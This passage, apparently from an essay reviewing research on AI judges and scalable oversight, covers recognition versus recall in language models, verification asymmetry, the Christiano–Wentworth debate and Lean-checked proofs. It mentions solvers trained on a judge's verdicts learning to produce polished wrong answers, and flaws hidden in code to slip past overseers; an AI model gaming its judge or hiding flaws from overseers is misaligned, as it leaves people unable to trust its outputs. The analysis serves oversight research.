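The most direct test uses near-miss wrong answers, such as a date that is off by one year or a cube root given as 33 instead of 23. A judge that rejects these and accepts the correct answers can make fine distinctions, but the test doesn't show whether it does so by remembering, checking or solving. Asking the judge to answer the question before it sees any proposed answer helps to identify solving. Near-misses that researchers write may differ from a solver's real mistakes or be recognizable by their awkward wording, so it also helps to include wrong answers that the solver actually gave.

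Researchers test whether a verdict depends on phrasing by rewording the question or writing the answer in an equivalent form. If the judge accepts "one half" and rejects "0.5", something other than correctness affected at least one of the verdicts. Stable verdicts are weaker evidence, because a judge with a firm false belief will give the same wrong verdict however the question is worded.

To measure the effect of style, researchers can write each right answer and each wrong answer in a polished and a clumsy version. Suppose a judge accepts these shares:

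| | Polished | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95% | 70% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 20% |

Correctness raises acceptance by 35 points among polished answers and 50 among clumsy ones, an average of 42.5. Polish raises acceptance by 25 points among correct answers and 40 among wrong ones, an average of 32.5. The judge is most easily misled by polished wrong answers. Even if polish had made no difference, the judge could still have been guessing or relying on another cue, such as length.

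*The Silent Judge* (2025) applies the same idea to the source of an answer. A model chooses the better of two responses, which the researchers label as coming from a human, a language model, an expert or an unknown source, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. The researchers change only these labels, so any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the labels.

Correcting for guessing means subtracting what a judge could score without any knowledge. Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge has to score above 0.9 before it gets any credit. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options, the traditional correction estimates the share of questions that a judge knows as

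(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *p* is the share it gets right. A judge who gets 70% right with four options would know 60% of the answers and guess the rest. But the formula assumes that a judge who does not know the answer guesses evenly among all four. If the judge could always rule out two of them, the estimate would be 40%. In either case the correction applies to a whole set of verdicts and cannot identify which ones were guesses.

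The set also has to be large enough to make a high score by luck unlikely. A judge that flips a coin will be right on at least 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions about 17% of the time, but on at least 70 of 100 only about 0.004% of the time.

In another test, researchers show a judge two incompatible answers to the same question on separate occasions. If the judge accepts both, researchers can tell that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing the right answer, so the test is useful for questions that no available person can settle. If the judge accepts both answers in ten of 100 pairs, it has made at least ten errors. But if it accepts only one answer, that answer may still be wrong, and rejecting both may be correct.

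Davidson and colleagues found that some models accepted both an outdated fact and its replacement. They give the example of two people who disagree about an old basketball score. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of correct scores from that period and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would accept only the correct score in 70% of such disputes, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. These figures match the results of multiplying the rates for correct and wrong scores, a method that is exact only if the model's two verdicts are independent. A model that accepted answers more readily on some questions than on others would accept both scores more often than calculated.

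Finally, researchers can let the judge abstain. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 75 of 100 answers. When it is allowed to say "I can't tell", it does so on 40 of them, and it is right on 54 of the other 60, or 90%. Its original verdicts on the 40 were right 21 times, about as often as coin flips would be. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy on the rest near 75%, so this judge has some ability to tell which answers it can judge, much like the people in Hart's experiment on the feeling of knowing.

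Abstention does not remove confident mistakes, such as those caused by a wrong answer that feels familiar. Researchers also need to test abstention on verdicts specifically. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, declined to answer most questions about thinly covered facts but did not abstain in the same way when asked to verify answers to them.

### Whether reliability is enough

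An overseer could object that none of this matters as long as the judge is usually right. A developer who has measured a judge's accuracy at 95% can use its verdicts without asking how it reaches them. Goldman's theory gives the objection some support, since it requires only that the knower have a reliable way of telling things apart, not reasons. Goldman even thinks it natural to say that an automatic door "knows" someone is coming.

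But reliability in Goldman's sense depends on both a judge's record and how the judge would have done in relevant situations that did not occur. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Alvin Goldman's "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge"*, quotes the philosopher Michael Williams on how such theories depend on what people would have believed if circumstances had been slightly different. Henry might have identified a thousand barns correctly before he reached the district with the facades. His eyesight is just as good there, but if 90 of the next 100 barn-like objects are fakes, he will be right about only ten.

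A new solver can change a judge's circumstances just as abruptly, and training makes this more likely. If the judge rewards well-written wrong answers, the solver will learn to produce more of them, as though someone had put up more facades along Henry's route because he kept taking them for barns. A developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts therefore cannot ignore the possibility of such answers in the way that Stine's visitor could ignore the possibility of a painted mule, since ordinary zoos do not paint mules.

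The objection holds when little changes. A developer can rely on a judge's measured accuracy if the solver and the kinds of questions stay the same and the solver is not trained on the verdicts. If the solver changes, the developer can measure again, provided someone can label a new sample of answers. For questions that nobody can label, the developer has only the old measurement, and whether it still applies depends on how the judge reached its verdicts. A judge that cubes a proposed cube root will catch a wrong one from any solver, but a judge that trusts neat working will catch it only if the new solver's working is untidy when its answer is wrong.

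## Facts a model can recognize but not recall

A judge can check a proposed cube root by multiplying, but it can't calculate who played bass in a Scottish band of the 1980s. Unless it can look the answer up, it has to rely on memory. Testing models on simple facts like this is the closest equivalent to Hart's experiment, in which people recognized answers they had just failed to recall.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

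A model that gets a fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. To tell these failures apart, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Each fact has ten questions:

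- Two supply the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question about the bassist's name.
- Four supply no passage. Two ask in different words who the bassist was, and two give Paterson's name and ask for the band.
- Four repeat the questions without a passage, but with four options to choose from.

Each of thirteen models answered every question eight times, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage. It counts as known if the model passes all four questions that have neither passage nor options. Models answered the passage questions without first reasoning in writing, which developers call thinking, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had not stored. They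 answered the other questions both with and without thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

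Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% and 12%. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family had stored five times as many facts as the smallest, but it also had more stored facts that it could not recall.

Obscure facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. When it answered without thinking first, it could recall 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones.

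Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact but all four to know it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. This exaggerates the effect because real passes are not independent, but a fairer comparison would use fewer questions. For 17% of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 failed at least one of the two questions that ask for the bassist.

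The passage questions also measure recall rather than recognition, because the model gets a strong cue but never sees the answer. Only the multiple-choice questions show whether a model can pick out an answer it could not produce.

### Reversed questions

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer when asked what B is, a failure they called the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found a milder version in 12 of the 13 models they tested. GPT-5 could give the item that came later in the Wikipedia text for 83% of the facts it had encoded, but the item that came first for only 74%.

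When given four options to choose from, models no longer did worse on reversed questions. Nine models did better on them than on direct questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. The pattern held when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. The researchers concluded that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. Thinking cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine points to two, which supports this reading.

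Random guessing explains almost none of the results on this four-option test. The researchers shuffled the options so that the correct answer appeared in each position twice in eight attempts. A model that always picks option A therefore gets only two right and fails. A model that picks at random each time gets at least five right, enough to pass, on 2.7% of questions, and a fact counts only if the model passes both wordings.

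It is harder to show that the model did not answer by elimination. The options for the reversed question about Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question says that the band included former members of Friends Again, so a careful reader can rule out that option. When the question asks for the bassist, two of the wrong options are James Grant and Stuart Kerr, the singer and drummer of Friends Again. A model that knew this would be left with Paterson and one other name.

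If the model then picks between the two names at random, it will pass a given wording 36% of the time and both wordings 13% of the time. If it instead prefers one name for an irrelevant reason, such as how often the name appears in print, it will choose that name in all eight attempts and be right on about half of such questions. Repeating a question therefore exposes guesses only when they are random. The nine models that did better on reversed questions could also have done so because the wrong options were easier to rule out.

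A judge also rarely gets four options to compare. If a solver wrongly answers "Deacon Blue", the judge has to reject it without seeing the correct answer, "Love and Money", beside it. A model may find the right answer the most plausible of four and still accept a wrong one shown alone.

### Learning and forgetting invented facts

Researchers cannot tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on ten paraphrases of every fact. The training data contained no questions. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to produce the answers and, separately, to judge proposed answers.

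All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could judge them well above chance but recall almost none. With more training, recall usually caught up, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap between the two at the end. Developers usually watch the training loss, a measure of error, but it did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while accuracy at judging them fell more slowly and leveled off much higher. Larger models and models that had trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to judge them.

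These results depend on which wrong answers the models had to reject. The researchers asked, for example, whether the invented drug Hoibalbali cures malaria. They chose real diseases because there is no settled answer to whether an invented drug cures some other invented disease. But a model could pass this test without remembering which drug went with which disease, by accepting any pair in which both names were invented. Offering it a different drug from the same training set would be a harder test. Recognition may have come first partly because the test for it was easier.

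Strict marking may also make a model's recall look worse than it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. Its accuracy when it had to produce answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training but was marked wrong on afterward. In 77% of these cases, the marking scheme required an exact match, and the model's answer failed only because it was too long or in the wrong format. When the researchers first showed the model four sample answers, it got 90% of the 300 right. The medical questions were multiple-choice, so the training also gave the model practice in the format where its accuracy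 barely changed.

Davidson and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting an answer of any length as right if it contained the invented name.

### Accepting both the old answer and the new one

To simulate a fact changing, Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on the same sentences with a different answer. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge the old one, they still accepted it, along with the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

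When only the new answer is true, the model is right to accept it, but it also accepts the old one, so its acceptance does not show that it can tell the current fact from the outdated one. The outdated answer is a wrong answer that a solver could easily give, which makes it a relevant alternative in Goldman's sense. The model was exposed to both statements before and treats both as true, much as people in Jacoby's experiment mistook familiar names for famous ones.

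Testing a model with ordinary wrong answers can hide this failure. Suppose a model always accepts both the old answer and the new, correct one, but rejects every name it has not seen with that question. Its balanced accuracy is 1 if the wrong answers in the test are random names, but 0.5 if they are the old answers, because it then accepts every wrong answer as well as every correct one.

Accepting both answers is partly defensible, because no sentence in the model's training denied the old one. It is also reasonable when a question has more than one correct answer, as when a disease has two cures. The experiment is therefore a fair test only when the old and new answers can't both be true.

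Song charts provide such facts, since each position goes to one song a week. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families whether a particular song had held a particular position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. Some wrong songs came at random from that week's top ten, and others had held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later. The models were worse at rejecting songs from nearby weeks, especially those one week away.

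With GPT 5.4, the problem was greater for songs from earlier weeks, as one would expect if the model retained outdated answers. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was about equal for songs from earlier and later weeks. A song that reached the position only later was never the outdated answer for that week, so Gemini's mistakes may come from generally confusing similar facts.

When a fact had changed, the models' own answers were more accurate than their verdicts on proposed answers. An overseer who suspects an answer is out of date could therefore ask the judge to answer the question before seeing the proposed answer.

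### A disputed basketball score

GPT 5.4 judged both proposals in the dispute over an old basketball score. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. When Davidson and colleagues asked it to produce scores from the same period, it was right about 50% of the time.

If GPT 5.4's two verdicts are independent, it accepts exactly one score in about 73% of disputes, and that score is correct 97% of the time. In the other 27%, it accepts both scores or neither, which does not settle the dispute. If the two people settle those cases by flipping a coin, the person with the correct score wins 84% of all disputes, which is also the model's balanced accuracy.

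GPT 5.4's 84% accuracy in these disputes overstates the share of scores it recognizes, because a random guess would settle half of them correctly. A random guess at a basketball score is almost never right, so the 84% isn't directly comparable to the model's 50% recall. A better comparison uses the games whose scores the model could not recall.

The published rates set a minimum for GPT 5.4's performance on the games whose scores it could not recall. Suppose it judged every score correctly for the half of the games it could recall. To accept 80% of true scores and reject 88% of false ones overall, it must then have accepted 60% of the true scores and rejected 76% of the false ones for the other half, a balanced accuracy of 0.68. If it made any mistakes on games it could recall, it must have done better than this on the rest. On these figures, the model recognized some scores that it could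 not produce. However, each of the three rates has a margin of error of five to seven points, and if all three were off by that much in the unfavorable direction, the minimum would fall to 0.5, which is chance.

The same calculation applies to the averages over three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers.

| Model | Facts recalled | Balanced accuracy on all facts | Minimum on facts not recalled |
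|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

A model that judged perfectly when it could recall the fact, and flipped a coin when it could not, would produce almost the same averages. The models may not have worked that way. They probably misjudged some facts they could recall, and if so, they did better than chance on the facts they could not. But a higher score for judging than for recall is not, by itself, evidence that they recognized anything they could not recall.

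The averages also combine very different facts. The models could usually recall stock index values from recent years but had learned little about old lottery draws. Davidson and colleagues found the clearest gap between recognition and recall on facts with some coverage but not much, such as basketball scores from a decade ago.

Even there, the models may have known only part of the answer. The researchers made false scores by changing the true ones by one to ten points, which sometimes changes the winner. A model that remembers only which team won can reject the false scores that name the wrong winner.

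Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not improve its recall of these facts, which stayed at 45%. The model accepted more of the true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%, down from 64%). Calderon and colleagues had found that thinking helped models recall between 40% and 65% of the encoded facts they otherwise missed. But they compared thinking with no thinking, and their questions were mostly about named people, places and events, which offer more related facts to reason from than the closing value of a stock index does.

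### Knowledge in a model's internal states

A model's verdicts may also fail to reflect information it has stored. As a model reads text, it computes hidden states, long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether these states contain information about correct answers that the model's output doesn't show.

They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways, including:

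1. the probability that the model would produce it;
2. the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether it was correct;
3. the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states and estimates whether the answer is correct.

The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could answer, so that it could not learn the test facts itself. They measured knowledge of a fact as

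*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

This is like a forced choice repeated for every possible pair, so a generally high or low level of scores has no effect on it. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 scored the answers as follows:

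| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model never produced the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge that answer, the model rated it almost certainly correct, but it rated the wrong answer "BMW Group" just as highly. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

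The probe ranked answers better than either of the other methods across all three models and all four types of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best score based on the model's output, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In every setting, asking the model whether an answer was correct also ranked answers better than using its probability of producing them. This is direct evidence, without relying on a probe, that models can judge some facts better than they can recall them.

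For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe gave the highest score to a correct answer that the model had never produced. The probe is unlikely to have selected these answers based on how probable they were under the model, since the model almost never gave them.

A probe with a high *K* can still be a poor judge of single answers. In the Volvo example, the probe's highest score was 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every answer, including the two correct ones. Using the probe as a judge would require finding a cutoff that works across questions or giving it several answers to compare.

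An overseer that replies only "True" or "False" also does not benefit from what a probe finds. In the Volvo example, it would accept BMW as the answer. To use the hidden knowledge, a developer needs access to the overseer's hidden states and enough questions with known answers to train a probe.

### Judging its own answers or someone else's

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that judging gave almost no advantage on factual questions. Qwen 2 models each produced 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and then judged their own answers. The researchers kept the answers each model rated highly and subtracted the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of the kept ones. They called the difference the generation-verification gap, which is verifier gain for a model that judges itself.

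The gap was below one percentage point at every model size. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, got 41.45% of its answers right, and filtering the answers raised its accuracy by 0.28 points. Song and colleagues had expected this result, reasoning that a model can produce a fact only if it learned the fact in training, and that judging its answers would add little information.

One possible reason for the conflict with the other studies is that these models judged only their own answers. If all 128 answers are wrong, no filter can find a right one. The wrong answers are also hard to reject because they were plausible enough for the model to generate. A judge that receives answers from another source may see a correct one that it would never have produced.

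Gekhman and colleagues tested both situations with the same models and questions. Their models normally gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. When the probe picked the best of a model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. The wrong answers were the model's own in both cases, so the additional improvement came from supplying the right one.

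This comparison supports the explanation but does not settle it. Song and colleagues measured improvement over an average sampled answer, not over the model's usual one. By that standard, the probe raised accuracy much further, from 13.3% to 23.7%, even without outside help. But picking the answer the model was most likely to produce, which requires no judging, already gave 22.3%. The probe added only 1.4 points to that, which is closer to the near-zero gap in Qwen 2.

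Davidson and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their experiments, the gap closed once a model had seen a fact enough times. They suggest that the Qwen 2 models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for recall to catch up. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the models getting most of their answers wrong. It could still be true if nearly every fact was either one the models knew well or one they had barely seen.

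The way the models gave their verdicts could also matter. Song and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and took one verdict per answer. On math problems, the same judging method often failed to help smaller models. A direct test would have one model judge both its own answers and a stronger solver's answers to the same questions. Judging the stronger solver's answers is closer to an overseer's work, because that solver will sometimes give correct answers that the overseer would not have found in 1,000 attempts.

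## Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it

A judge can test some answers instead of relying on memory, as with the bond yield and the cube root. The main argument for weak overseers relies on answers like these:

1. Many answers take less effort or skill to check than to find.
2. The tasks that overseers will have to judge are of this kind.
3. Therefore a weaker judge can oversee a stronger solver.

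Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Solving a Sudoku means trying many combinations of numbers, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good answer is and a judge can check many answers at once, each within seconds. It also helps if the judge's verdicts track quality closely and the judge can rank the answers by quality.

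Wei also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, has defended the second premise in online discussions, arguing that judging is easier than producing in nearly every field. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea they couldn't have come up with, and engineers can test a graphics chip far more easily than they can build one. Christiano extends the claim to philosophy and to ideas for aligning AI, but admits that the evidence there is less objective. Many of the examples assume that the judge has help, such as experiments, the code behind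 a result or a clear explanation from whoever did the work.

The argument also confuses effort with skill. A mathematician may need only a week to check a proof that took a colleague three years to find, but someone who has never studied the field could not check it even in three years. The conclusion follows only if checking the answer is within the weaker judge's ability as well as quicker than finding it.

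### Factoring, Sudoku and certificates

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. One method is to divide 8,633 by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, divides it exactly 97 times. A judge who receives the answer "89 and 97" needs only one multiplication to check it.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a split second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that RSA encryption, which protects much of internet traffic, depends on this difference. The same post gives the example of differential equations. Students learn to solve these with tricks that their textbooks don't always justify, but they can check a solution by substituting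 it into the equation.

A certificate is extra material that lets a judge check an answer quickly. If the claim is that 8,633 is not prime, its factor 89 is a certificate. If the claim is that a Sudoku has a solution, the completed grid is a certificate. The judge confirms that the grid keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

Computer scientists use this idea to define a class of yes-or-no questions called NP. A question belongs to NP if every case where the answer is "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check. "Short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. One example is whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution. NP includes a class called P, which contains the questions that a program can answer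 that quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find.

Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a certificate, but someone still has to find it and give it to the judge. Problems in NP aren't necessarily hard, since NP includes everything in P. The definition of NP also doesn't guarantee certificates for "no" answers. If a large Sudoku has no solution, for example, there is no completed grid to show, so the judge may have to follow an argument that rules out every possible grid. Nobody knows how to keep such arguments short for all puzzles.

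The theory also assumes that the checking program makes no mistakes. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) assumes that checking is easier than solving for language models, on the grounds that most people believe P and NP differ and that models agree with most people. But a belief about how computing time grows does not show that a particular model can carry out a particular check.

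Wu and Yao's experiments are better evidence. Models solved more problems correctly when told to first check an arbitrary answer, such as "1". The improvement was much larger in math than on graduate-level science questions. A math problem usually states the conditions its answer must meet, whereas a science question may depend on facts the model does not know. One of Wu and Yao's examples is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so a judge can reject that answer without knowing that the right one is 5 cents.

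### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that it is nearly circular to cite NP as evidence that checking an answer is easier than finding it. NP consists of questions whose answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, then checking is easier than finding for some of these questions, but we can't infer that the same is true of questions outside NP.

Wentworth gives a counterexample in which the task is to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy to do, for instance with a program that prints a word and ends. But no method can tell, for every program someone might submit, whether it will halt, so checking an answer can be impossible.

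Christiano replied that an overseer does not have to judge every possible answer. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one barely over six inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, an overseer who receives a program that may or may not halt can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. This lowers the overseer's true positive rate, because some rejected programs would have halted, but it keeps the overseer from accepting wrong answers.

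Rejecting answers that the overseer can't check works as long as the solver can produce one that is easy to check. A programmer can always write a simpler program that halts, but a doctor who asks which of two drugs is safer for a patient can't get an obvious answer by rejecting the difficult ones. When hard-to-check answers are better than simple ones, rejecting them also gives up some of the benefit of using a stronger solver.

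### Why "there is no bug" is hard to check

Wentworth is more broadly concerned about claims that cover every possible case, especially when someone may be trying to deceive the judge. Someone who claims that a program has a bug can usually prove it by giving the judge one input that makes the program go wrong, which the judge can then test. No single input can prove that the program has no bug, because that claim covers all inputs.

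Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that takes two ordinary 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Random tests find common failures but are likely to miss rare ones. If a bug appears on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss it 99% of the time, and a million tests will still miss it 37% of the time. A programmer who wanted to hide a flaw could make it appear on only one input.

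Wei notes that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a math contest or tests for a programming problem. An expert does the difficult work once, and a much weaker judge can then check any number of answers. But tests cover only the failures their writer thought of, and a stronger solver may fail in other ways.

Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how much the difficulty matters. Christiano argued that an overseer benefits from any reasonable chance of catching a fault, just as auditors deter fraud without catching all of it. He also looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth answered that people would seldom notice the flaws that are hardest to recognize,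 so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour or ten hours to recognize, and can settle disputes about security by trying the attack.

Christiano's evidence is about judges who have been shown a flaw, but an overseer deciding whether to approve a program has usually been shown none, which is the case Wentworth worries about. If another model searches the program and reports no flaws, the overseer still has to decide whether that model would have found and reported one. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the harm a missed flaw could do. Catching half of the faulty programs is useful if each fault wastes an afternoon, but not if one fault could shut down a hospital.

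### Seventeen million lines of proof

A claim about infinitely many cases can still have a certificate if someone can prove it. The most extreme example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

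An ordinary proof leaves many steps to the reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The kernel doesn't need to judge which steps are promising, so it can check a proof that it could never have produced.

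The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these programs checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

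Using several programs guards against errors in any one of them. Lean's own kernel had turned out to have a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of the other checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The community also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

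On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. Other readers could examine each problem for themselves. If nobody had found any, mathematicians still would not have known whether the draft was correct, whereas the Lean checks settled the question for Alpöge's proof in a day.

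A formal proof makes the judge's work easier by giving the solver more to do, and until recently the extra work was very large. Hales estimates that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 years of human work. In 2026, Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Five days after Alpöge's release, a team at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the Riemann proof, with 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein checked it with six kernels in five hours. As AI makes certificates easier to produce, a weak judge can check more mathematics.

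### What people still have to judge

Lean's kernel checks that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 among these numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

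Someone who knows Lean would spot this mistake at once. The Riemann hypothesis was also an easy case, because experts had already examined its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. According to Anthropic, the only mathematics people wrote for the Fermat project was the one-line statement of the theorem.

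Other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved a version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The essential definitions for that version take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

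That evidence rules out some mistakes more reliably than others. If a mistake makes the statement false, as in the Fermat example, a sound checker will reject any attempted proof. If a mistake makes the statement weaker than intended, the statement may become easier to prove. The mistake would then help a solver trying to produce a proof, and the kernel would accept the result.

The statement can also be correct but not the one readers assume. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research translated into Lean by AI, warns that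 people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

To check software with a proof checker, an overseer would need a formal statement of what the program should do. "This function returns the list in alphabetical order" is easy to state precisely. Nobody has a comparable definition of "this AI system will not harm its users", so the checker has nothing to compare the system with.

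### Judging research proposals

Many tasks have no answer key, tests or formal statement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such task that matters for Christiano's claim, picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test did not cover. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

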